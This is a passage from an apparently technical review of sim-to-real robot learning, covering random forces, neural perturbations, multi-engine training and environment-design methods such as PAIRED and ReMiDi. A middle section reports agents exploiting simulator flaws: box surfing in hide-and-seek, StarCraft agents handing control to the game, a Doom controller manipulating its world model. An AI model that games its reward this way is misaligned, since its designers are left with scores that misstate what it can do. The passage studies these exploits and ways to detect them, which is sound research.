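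The arm had to reach a point to within 1 cm, push a block to within 3 cm of a goal, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal without falling off. These are the success rates on the real arm for policies without memory:

| Task | Trials per method | Fixed parameters | Randomized parameters | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 21 | 19% | 62% | 86% |
| Pushing | 21 | 19% | 33% | 81% |
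| Sliding | 7 | 0% | 0% | 14% |

In sliding, the policy trained with random forces succeeded in one of seven trials and let the object fall in 57% of them. The policy trained with randomized parameters never dropped the object, but it never reached the goal. In pushing, the policy trained with randomized parameters succeeded in only 55% of its simulated trials, compared with 100% for the policy trained with random forces, so part of its disadvantage came from harder training rather than poor transfer. Valassakis and colleagues conclude that there was no clear overall winner, but that random forces did at least as well for much less effort.

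Adding memory usually made Valassakis and colleagues' policies worse. With random forces, it cut success at reaching from 86% to 10%. Peng and colleagues found the opposite with their puck-pushing arm. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their six- to eight-second episodes may have been too short for a policy to learn about its environment, or that the policies with memory needed more tuning.

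### Disturbances that last

Forces that change randomly at every step tend to cancel out. If each step adds a torque drawn evenly from −10 to 10 Nm, the average over 100 steps is usually within about 1 Nm of zero. A heavy payload could instead apply a steady 10 Nm to a joint in one direction throughout. A policy trained with rapidly changing forces gets practice at recovering from jolts but little at resisting a steady pull.

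This weakness showed up in legged robots. *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala et al., 2024) reports that plain random forces produced the least robust policies of the methods compared. The paper then tests a torque offset that stays constant for a whole episode. If a controller pulls a joint towards its target with 15 Nm per radian of error, an offset of 1.5 Nm moves the joint's resting position by 0.1 radians, much as a payload or a badly calibrated joint would. A torque that changes at every step mainly affects how quickly the joint reaches its target, so its effect resembles that of friction or delay.

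The final method gave constant offsets to half of the simulated robots and rapidly changing torques to the other half. In simulated stair climbing with varied body masses, this improved the success rate by an average of 53% over plain random forces. Offsets alone did about as well, which suggests that they accounted for most of the gain. Both versions often came close to, and sometimes outperformed, a policy trained with randomized parameters and a motor model learned from robot data.

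Campanaro and colleagues then ran the mixed method on two real four-legged robots. One of them, ANYmal C, has springs in its motors that the training simulation did not model. It walked over uneven ground outdoors, which is further evidence that a policy can cope with physics missing from its simulator. They compared the mixed method with other methods only in simulation, so the comparison does not show how much better it was on hardware.

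*In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) changes the force on a robot hand and its tool by a small random amount at each step, so that pushes can build up in one direction. The paper reports that this made the hand's grip more robust to external disturbances.

### Random disturbance functions on a humanoid

Many of the effects missing from a simulator depend on what the robot is doing, so they are neither random from step to step nor constant. A spring, for example, pulls harder the further a joint moves. Cha and colleagues therefore randomize the rule that generates the disturbance. At the start of each episode, they give a small neural network random weights. The network takes in the robot's current state, including its joint angles, velocities and foot contacts, and outputs torques of up to 50 Nm on the joints and forces of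 up to 80 N on the body.

Training updates the walking policy but not this network. The network's weights stay fixed for one episode, so the robot faces a consistent but arbitrary set of disturbances. New weights in the next episode produce different disturbances. The disturbances shrink to zero as the network's inputs do, because the team assumed that the simulator is most accurate when the robot is still, in its default pose and not touching anything.

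The team compared these neural perturbations with ordinary domain randomization and with the random forces of Campanaro and colleagues, using the humanoid TOCABI. All three methods also randomized the delay between computing and carrying out an action. The policies trained in Isaac Gym, and the team then tested them in MuJoCo with a 250 Nm/rad spring added to each joint. With a command to walk at 0.8 m/s, the average speeds were:

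| Training method | Ordinary joints | High damping and friction | Added springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized parameters | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Neural perturbations | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With springs, two of the three policies trained with randomized parameters collapsed and the third made no progress. These policies were already slow with ordinary joints, so the springs don't explain their whole shortfall. Comparing random forces with neural perturbations is more informative, because both produced good walking before the team added the springs. With springs, even the policy trained with neural perturbations moved the robot at less than half the commanded speed, possibly because the springs' torque exceeds the 50 Nm training limit once a joint moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its starting angle.

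A second simulated test combined soft ground, rough terrain, and feet with a different shape and mass. All three policies trained with randomized parameters fell within six seconds. Of the three trained with random forces, one fell after 12 seconds and another after 52. All three trained with neural perturbations lasted the full minute, averaging 0.47 m/s when commanded to move at 0.8 m/s. Because the team changed the ground and the feet together, the test doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the soft ground alone.

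All three methods did about equally well when the real robot walked on the ordinary laboratory floor, which was somewhat uneven and slippery. Neural perturbations gave slightly better control of forward and sideways speed, and randomized parameters gave better control of turning. The team then fitted heavier feet and extra batteries and had the robot walk at 0.4 m/s across a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every policy trained with neural perturbations crossed the mat, while every policy trained with randomized parameters fell. Some of the policies trained with random forces crossed, and others failed or veered badly.

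The gym-mat result is the strongest evidence that the advantage seen in simulation carries over to hardware, but it comes from only three policies per method and a mat two metres long. If randomized parameters and neural perturbations were equally good, three failures among six policies would all be in the randomized-parameter group about one time in 20.

Cha and colleagues also ran 2,048 simulated robots for 20 seconds each in worlds drawn from the ranges used for ordinary domain randomization. Policies trained on exactly those ranges succeeded 94.1% of the time, while policies trained with neural perturbations succeeded 99.7% of the time. Missing physics can't explain this difference, because the test varied only what the domain-randomized policies had trained on. Neural perturbations may have made training easier, since half of the simulated robots trained without any disturbance, but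 that can't be the whole explanation. Policies trained with random forces used the same arrangement and succeeded only 82.3% of the time.

### What the broader perturbations leave out

These results count against relying on variation in a list of named parameters. They do not refute training diversity, because random forces and random disturbance functions are also forms of it. But training on a broader family of disturbances still has limits.

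A disturbance stronger than any in training can still defeat the policy, but training with stronger disturbances can produce worse behavior. When Campanaro and colleagues applied random forces of more than 5 N to the body of the ANYmal C robot, it learned to hop with all four feet at once. The gait resisted pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so the team disturbed only the joints. This is another example of randomizing too widely.

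The neural perturbations of Cha and colleagues also depend only on the robot's current observations, which include its previous action but no earlier history, so they can imitate hysteresis only crudely. Mud that keeps the shape of an earlier footprint raises the same difficulty. So do joints with a flexible part between the motor and the limb, because the torque depends on the difference between the motor's position and the limb's. The simulated springs were an easier test, since their torque depended only on the joint's angle.

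The new family does not include everything in the old one. Extra inertia acts as a torque proportional to acceleration, which is not one of the network's inputs. The network also applies no torque to the robot's body, and delay still needed its own randomized parameter.

Applying random forces to a simulated robot's joints does not reproduce errors in its sensors, so those errors need separate treatment. Valassakis and colleagues combined random forces with noisy and delayed observations. Although the combination should cover more kinds of mismatch between simulation and reality, success on the real arm fell from 86% to 71% in reaching and from 81% to 38% in pushing. They suggest that more tuning might have improved these results.

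Designers can instead extend the simulator by writing better equations, learning the missing dynamics from robot data, or training across several physics engines. *MILD* (2026) improves the equations for two-legged robots with a contact model that computes how force varies across the foot as the ground deforms. Its controllers adapted to real surfaces with a wide range of stiffness.

Yamamori and colleagues reverse the usual strategy by making the real motors behave like the simulated ones. A fast controller on each joint compares the motor's movement with that of an ideal simulated motor and corrects the difference. On a motor with a 99:1 gear, this reduced the average deviation from the simulated angle to 0.0026 radians, compared with 0.049 for the manufacturer's controller. In a reaching task with a seven-joint arm, the average deviation from the simulated path was 2.6 mm, compared with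 37 mm for the manufacturer's controller and 4.7 mm for a simple hand-tuned one. The method works only while the motor is strong and fast enough to follow the ideal movement, and it cannot make soft ground behave like a hard floor.

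## Can agents exploit simulator flaws that every randomized version shares?

A policy can fail when the simulator omits a real physical effect, because training never prepared it for that effect. A flaw can do more damage if it also offers a way to earn reward, because training then steers the policy towards exploiting it. Behaviour that works only because of an error or shortcut in the simulator is called a simulator artifact. According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, Brooks wrote in 1992 about controllers that come to depend on effects found only in simulation. Koos and others suggested in 2010 that the best-scoring solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator reproduces poorly.

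Suppose a simulator advances in steps of 5 milliseconds and checks for collisions only at the end of each step. A box moving at 10 m/s travels 5 cm per step, so it can pass through a wall 2 cm thick without registering a contact. A robot rewarded for delivering boxes quickly may throw one through the wall by accident, and the high reward makes it more likely to repeat the throw. Randomizing the box's mass changes how hard the robot must throw, but the policy can learn to adjust for that. The time step stays the same, so the throw works in every training world, and each new world gives the policy more practice at it.

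The same reasoning applies to the simplified shapes a simulator uses to detect collisions, and to its contact solver, which calculates the forces between touching bodies. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolySim* that even extensive randomization leaves a simulator's contact solver, time-stepping method and motor model unchanged.

### What more simulated worlds can correct

Training on a limited sample of worlds causes a separate error, which more worlds do reduce. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, call it simulation optimization bias. Draw n worlds ξ₁, …, ξₙ from the training distribution, and write a policy's average return on them as

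Ĵₙ(π) = [J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ)] / n.

Let π̂ₙ be the policy with the highest average on this sample, and π* the policy with the highest average J over the whole distribution. On the sample, π̂ₙ scores at least as well as π*, since it is the best policy there. The sample average of π* is right on average, because the choice of π* does not depend on which worlds came up. Therefore

bias = E[Ĵₙ(π̂ₙ)] − J(π*) ≥ 0.

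The best score on a sample of n worlds tends to overstate what any policy can achieve across the distribution. On average, this overstatement shrinks or stays the same as n increases. Leaving out each of n+1 worlds in turn gives n+1 samples of n worlds. Choosing the best policy separately for each of these samples gives an average score at least as high as choosing one policy for all n+1 worlds.

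In an invented example, half of all floors are grippy and half are slippery. One gait scores 1 on grippy floors and 0 on slippery ones, and another does the reverse, so each averages 0.5. A third policy exploits a flaw shared by every simulated floor, scoring 0.95 on all of them but 0 on any real floor. Training selects the policy with the highest average on the sampled floors.

| Sampled floors | Average score of the better gait | Overstatement for the gaits | Chance that training selects the trick |
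|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.04 | almost 100% |

When the agent trains on one floor, a gait that happens to suit that floor scores higher than the trick. With ten floors, a gait can outscore the trick only if all ten are of the same type. Training on more floors therefore rules out the lucky gaits and leaves the trick with clearly the highest score. The trick's training score of 0.95 also accurately predicts its score on new simulated floors, so testing on held-out floors from the same simulator would not expose it.

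sim2realai's *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies* (2019), a post by Muratore, treats the inaccuracy of physics engines and the optimism of sample-based training as two separate problems. It then describes SPOTA, a method that addresses the optimism. SPOTA estimates how far a candidate policy falls short of the best policy it could have found, and keeps adding worlds until an upper confidence limit on that shortfall is small enough. The resulting guarantee covers a move to another world from the same distribution. It says nothing about a world with a different contact solver. SPOTA's policies did transfer to real hardware in two experiments, according to Muratore and colleagues, but the guarantee alone could not have ensured that.

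### Agents that broke their environments

The best-known examples come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned +1 per step when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. The simulator varied the number of agents and boxes, the box shapes, the starting positions and the layout of walls and rooms between episodes.

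The hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place far from the fort. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million episodes the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the fort. This worked because on every level, whatever the layout, an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could grab it and push itself forward, taking the box along. A real person couldn't do this because they would have nothing to push against.

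The hiders also learned to remove ramps from the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and it passed through the wall. Packt Hub, a technology news site, adds that seekers found an angle at which running at a wall with a ramp launched them upwards.

Baker and colleagues also varied how much they randomized. Agents learned box surfing in all three settings with random walls and rooms, but in none of the four settings without walls. In two of the settings without walls, the hiders ran away while holding boxes as shields. Variety seems to have helped the agents discover tool use in general, including box surfing. The comparison is imperfect because removing the walls changes the game as well as making it less varied.

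In another case from Dharna and colleagues, the flaw was in the software around the game. Researchers were training agents to command small armies in StarCraft II. The agents learned to walk out of the area in which they had control, and the game's own fairly competent program then took over and won the battles for them. The rewards rose as if the agents were learning to fight, so the researchers discovered the problem only by watching them play.

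Training on physical equipment does not necessarily prevent such tricks. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects designs, to configure a real circuit that should produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One design scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying emissions from nearby computers instead of generating its own signal. Those computers were present in every test, just as a contact solver is in every simulated world.

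Collections like these show that exploitation happens, but not how often. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) draws its cases from 90 submissions by researchers in the field, and some of those cases revealed hidden bugs in code. People submit surprising results and rarely report uneventful training runs. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, a post about the hide-and-seek study, says that agents exploit their environment or its physics "quite often", but gives no rate. The hide-and-seek and StarCraft agents never had to work outside their software, so these cases do not measure how much real-world performance a robot would lose by exploiting simulator flaws.

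### An agent that exploited a learned simulator

A simulator can also be a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber built one for a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

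In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move so that it vanished. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. While searching for a high score, the controller could therefore find ways to manipulate the predictions.

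The prediction network outputs a range of possible next moments and picks one at random. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. A score above 750 counts as solving the task, and a random policy scores 210.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
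|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit in the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. Raising the temperature to 1.15 cut the score in the learned game by more than half and increased the real score more than fivefold. At 1.30 the real score fell again, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to the learned game being too difficult. Each score is an average over 100 attempts, so the table does not show how much separately trained controllers would differ.

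This is good evidence that some randomness helps, but exploitation explains only part of the pattern. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller didn't need to exploit a flaw and had nothing to learn from. Raising the temperature helped partly because it made the monsters shoot fireballs again.

The added randomness also acted directly on the faulty predictions. Suppose a trick works only if 20 predictions in a row favor the controller. If each does so 99% of the time, the trick works in 82% of attempts, but at 90% it works in only 12%, and dodging becomes the better strategy. Randomizing where the player starts would not have this effect, because the controller could still make fireballs vanish from any position. The random forces and disturbance functions that helped robots cope with missing physics might similarly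 disrupt a trick that depends on precise movements.

Ha and Schmidhuber also suggest repairing the model by running the trained controller in the real game, retraining the model on recordings of those runs, training the controller again, and repeating the cycle. This suits the problem well because a controller that relies on a false prediction will collect data in the situations where the model is wrong. One round was enough for their simple tasks, and they proposed repeating the process for harder ones. The method requires access to the real environment, which for a robot means carrying out the faulty behaviour on hardware.

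Dharna and colleagues note that researchers increasingly train agents inside learned models, yet their 2026 collection still uses the Doom controller as its example of an agent exploiting such a model. Today's world models are far larger than the Doom model, which was trained on random play, and are trained on far more data. They should therefore have fewer errors to exploit, but we cannot tell from the Doom result how many remain or how easily a stronger agent would find them.

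### Training in several physics engines

If the flaw lies in a physics engine, a designer can vary the engine itself. Lei and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid, each in up to three engines in parallel: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. Each policy had to imitate recorded human movements, and an attempt failed if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a metre. The team then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which was not used in training.

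Policies trained in one engine often failed badly in the others. These are their success rates:

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The team matched friction, motor settings, gravity and body properties across the engines as closely as possible, so much of the loss probably comes from differences in how the engines compute motion. This doesn't prove that the policies were exploiting flaws, because a policy that has experienced only one kind of contact may be unable to handle another.

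Training in all three engines raised success in MuJoCo to about 56%, 6.4 percentage points above training in IsaacGym alone. Lei and colleagues highlight the larger gain of 52.8 points over training in IsaacSim alone, which was the weakest baseline. Adding an engine did not always help. Policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, slightly less than policies trained only in Genesis. But the same pair reached 40% in IsaacGym, compared with 14% and 4% for policies trained in just one of the two engines.

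Lei and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary parameter randomization on a single movement. Policies trained with randomized parameters in one engine succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, as did a policy trained in two engines. The policy trained in three engines succeeded every time. The result favours varying the engine, but one movement is not enough to show that the advantage is general.

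They support the approach with a theorem showing that a mixture of engines can have a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine, provided that its largest deviation from reality in any situation is also smaller. This condition is demanding because errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If one engine makes a foot slide 1 cm too far and another makes it slide 1 cm too little, choosing between them at random still gives an error of 1 cm every time. Mixing helps when the engines make their worst errors in different situations. If one is 2 cm off when the foot lands and exact when it pushes off, and the other is the reverse, an even mixture has an average error of 1 cm in both situations. If both engines are 2 cm off on landing because both treat soft ground as rigid, mixing them does not reduce the error.

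Training on a mixture of engines can also remove a trick's advantage. In the example with two gaits, a trick that scored 0.95 in one engine and 0 in two others would average 0.32, so training would favor a gait that averaged 0.5 without the trick. A policy with memory could still work out which engine it was in and use the trick only where it worked.

A training round took 5.0 seconds with all three engines, compared with 2.1 seconds for IsaacGym alone, because the learner had to wait for the slowest engine. Lei and colleagues report that every policy they put on the real G1 worked without further training. Those policies were also trained with randomized parameters, and the paper gives no hardware results for policies trained in a single engine, so the benefit of the extra engines on real robots remains unmeasured.

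### Detecting tricks and ruling them out

Testing a policy in a second engine takes less work than training it in several. If a policy trained in IsaacGym succeeds every time there but only 23% of the time in Genesis, the gap is a clear warning before anyone risks a robot. The test reveals only flaws that the engines do not share. A ramp that slips through a wall in MuJoCo might stop at the wall in another engine, but box surfing would probably still work there, because it came from the rule for how agents push themselves, which a programmer would copy along with the rest of the game.

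Comparing simulated scores with real ones can reveal both kinds of flaw. Muratore and colleagues describe a measure by Kadian and others that correlates performance in simulation with performance in the matching real setting. A correlation near 1 means that improvements in simulation carry over. Muratore and colleagues interpret a correlation near 0 as a sign that agents have exploited the simulator, although noisy measurements on a real robot could also lower it. Kadian and others used the measure to choose better simulator settings, but this required real-world trials.

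Designers can also forbid movements that a robot should never make. Simulated walking tasks commonly end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues report that when Batra and others removed this rule while searching for a wide variety of gaits, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule had prevented this behaviour, but only because someone had thought to set a minimum height. In hide-and-seek, a penalty for leaving the play area likewise discouraged hiders from running away forever, but the designers had written no rule against box surfing.

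A more general remedy is to penalize any behavior that seems unlikely to transfer, so designers don't have to list forbidden movements. Muratore and colleagues describe later work in which Koos and others ran some controllers on a real robot and used the results to predict how well other controllers would do on it. Their search then balanced simulated performance against this prediction. But the predictor is a learned model, so a thorough enough search could find controllers that it wrongly rates as safe to transfer.

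## What do unsolvable or uninformative tasks do to training?

An agent learns nothing from many simulated levels. A program that places walls at random will sometimes seal off the goal and sometimes put it right next to the agent. It will also produce solvable mazes so long that an agent early in training never reaches the goal. Widening the range of levels can add more of these useless levels along with useful variety.

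### Counting the levels that teach

For levels where success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines learnability as p(1−p), where p is the agent's probability of success. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1−p is how much room it has to improve. The product is also the variance of the outcome, and it peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

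A policy with a single adjustable number θ shows how the success rate p affects learning speed. If p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)), the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1−p), so a small increase in θ raises the success rate about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01.

Suppose a generator produces these 100 levels:

| Type of level | Number | Success rate | Learnability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 60 | 0% | 0 |
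| Mastered | 30 | 100% | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 10 | 50% | 0.25 |

Only the last ten have any learnability, so an agent that trains on random levels spends 90% of its attempts on levels where every attempt ends the same way. Generating another 900 levels in the same proportions would not change this. A level that is possible but far too hard for the agent also has a learnability of zero, which makes it look just like an impossible one. (If the reward also includes partial credit, such as points for getting closer to the goal, the agent can still learn from failed attempts.)

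The invented numbers are plausible. In Rutherford and colleagues' experiments, randomly generated levels had an average learnability of 0.01 and an average success rate of 69% during training. Both averages can hold only if the agent almost always solved about 70% of the levels and almost never solved the rest. Some of those failures probably happened early in training, when the agent could do very little.

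Agents can also learn bad habits from impossible levels. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to find a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. An agent lost 1 point for each step that didn't reach the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it stepped into lava, it lost 15 points and the episode ended, even if the goal was there. Most of the possible goal positions were in the lava, and agents trained on random positions learned to jump in immediately.

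Jumping was a sensible response to the training levels. Suppose a search finds a reachable goal after 8 steps on average, while searching for an unreachable one uses all 20. If a fraction q of goals is unreachable, searching takes 8 + 12q steps on average, so jumping is the better choice once q exceeds 58%. The habit works very badly if every goal is reachable in deployment.

### Adversaries that build impossible levels

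In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm chooses the training levels instead of sampling them at random. One simple version uses an adversary, a program that looks for levels where the agent earns the lowest return. The easiest way to lower the return is to make the level impossible, which the adversary in Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments could do by putting the goal out of reach. They also let an adversary apply torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, raising its maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. After that, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

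Judging policies by their lowest return can also favour a useless policy. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A scores 0 on each of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. A has the better lowest return, because 0 is higher than −1. Minimising the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable return, would instead favour B, whose largest regret is 1 compared with 100 for A.

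PAIRED trains an adversary to build levels, using regret as its reward. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt each level, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. This reward is zero when the level is impossible, because both agents fail, and when both have mastered it. The adversary therefore has to find levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions give higher returns, the easiest such level gives the adversary the most reward, so difficulty should rise gradually as the protagonist improves.

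Dennis and colleagues prove that if this contest reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the protagonist nor the other two acting together can gain by changing strategy, the protagonist's largest regret is as small as possible. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, the gap between the two groups' scores is larger than the spread within either group, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there. A policy that makes its largest regret as small as possible must therefore solve every solvable level. Maximizing average return does not guarantee this, as the example of the icy floor showed.

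The PAIRED experiments tested whether the method makes agents more capable. On two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against the return-minimizing adversary. Agents trained on random levels failed every trial. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials per maze, but PAIRED's advantage over random levels is large. Other researchers have since proposed regret-based training, the approach PAIRED uses, as a remedy for wrong goals.

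PAIRED often performs worse than its theory suggests, because training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that in a maze the adversary must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. It often settles on a narrow set of designs. In a car-racing task, the adversary's early tracks gave the antagonist a lead that the protagonist never closed. The adversary could then keep earning reward with very simple tracks, and after 5 million steps the protagonist still could not drive around a plain circular track.

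The car-racing failure shows a weakness in measuring regret by comparing two learners. A large gap between their scores may mean that the level is at the right difficulty, or only that the protagonist has fallen far behind the antagonist. Mediratta and colleagues added a bonus that encourages more varied choices and had the protagonist learn to imitate the antagonist. With these and other changes, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods of the time.

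### Estimating regret from the agent's own predictions

Those leading methods select or edit levels instead of training a program to build them. Prioritized level replay, introduced by Jiang and others in 2021, generates levels at random, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring in a buffer for further training. It replays levels according to their rank by score and how long ago the agent last trained on them. In one common version, the rank part of the formula gives three stored levels weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. ACCEL makes small random changes to high-scoring levels, so it can build on levels it has already found.

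Since exact regret is rarely available, most methods estimate it with the agent's value function, V, which predicts the return it will earn from its current situation. Rutherford and colleagues describe two common estimates for an attempt of about T steps:

Positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ, 0 )

Maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ) is how much better step k went than predicted. The setting λ controls how much later values of δₖ count. Positive value loss measures how often and how far the agent does better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the agent's predictions with R_max, the highest return it has achieved on that level.

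Both depend on good predictions. Take a simplified case in which the agent makes one prediction at the start, and success earns 1. The table compares an agent that predicts its success rate on each level correctly with one that cannot tell the levels apart and always predicts 0.6:

| Level | Positive value loss, correct prediction | Maximum Monte Carlo, correct prediction | Positive value loss, always 0.6 | Maximum Monte Carlo, always 0.6 |
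|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Solved half the time | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

When the predictions are correct, both estimates are highest for the level that is solved half the time. (In this simple case, positive value loss equals p(1−p).) If the prediction is instead the same for every level, positive value loss is highest for the mastered level, and maximum Monte Carlo gives the mastered level and the useful one the same score.

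Rutherford and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated robot that navigates using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as highly as useful ones. They suggest the cause is poor value prediction, since the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

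They also measured the levels that each method stored during training:

| Source of levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 0.01 | 69% |
| Prioritized level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Prioritized level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
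| Selection by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The regret estimates removed many of the levels the agent could not solve, but mostly replaced them with levels it had already mastered. The stored levels were hardly more learnable than random ones.

The last row comes from their own method, Sampling for Learnability. By default, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p), trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, and regularly repeats the search. To test robustness, the team generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each trained agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again so that bad luck in the first test would not distort the result. Agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained with the older methods, although average success across all levels was similar.

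The experiment also tested regret itself, apart from the estimates of it. The team trained an agent with nearly exact regret by scoring levels as 1−p and allowing only solvable ones. This agent performed as well as the one trained by learnability. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did badly because impossible levels scored highest. Regret worked well when the solvable levels were known, but that information is usually unavailable.

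Learnability requires extra attempts to measure success rates, which is practical only when simulation is fast, and its formula, p(1−p), applies only to tasks with two outcomes. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other tasks by using the variance of the return. A level that gives returns of 2 and 6 equally often scores 4, while a level that always gives 6 scores 0. The paper's method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. It also rewards the adversary for spreading its choices over many levels, which helps in proving that training converges when the score is regret, though the proof does not cover learnability.

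### Regret that no policy can remove

Some regret comes from missing information, so even perfect knowledge of regret would not solve every problem. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. The agent can do no better than turn at random, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze.

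Suppose the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, where the regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them and could still improve on the ordinary ones. The resulting policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, so it satisfies the formal guarantee even if it performs very poorly on ordinary mazes.

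Choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's reward, can fill training with levels the agent cannot solve. In a game with 64 levers, one lever earns 1 and the others earn −1. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. On the rest it cannot, and the rewards are ten times larger. Guessing on these hidden levels earns about −9.7 on average, compared with 10 for the correct lever, so the regret stays near 19.7. Regret on a visible level never exceeds 2, so training concentrated on the hidden levels. The agent learned to guess, which was right about 1.6% of the time, and it failed on visible levels even though it could see which lever was correct.

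Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, a method that trains in rounds. The first round trains on the levels with the highest regret in the usual way. The next round keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise on those levels, removes levels that look the same to the agent, and trains on the levels with the highest regret among the rest. The process then repeats. They prove that each round preserves the worst-case guarantee and never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. In practice, they ran a few rounds, for example four, and used a single network that only approximately preserved its earlier behaviour.

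In the lever game, ReMiDi matched ordinary regret training on hidden levels and solved every visible one. The team also trained four simulated robots on a mixture of walking levels and levels where the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. These are the average walking scores over ten training runs:

| Robot | Highest regret | Lowest return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
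| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

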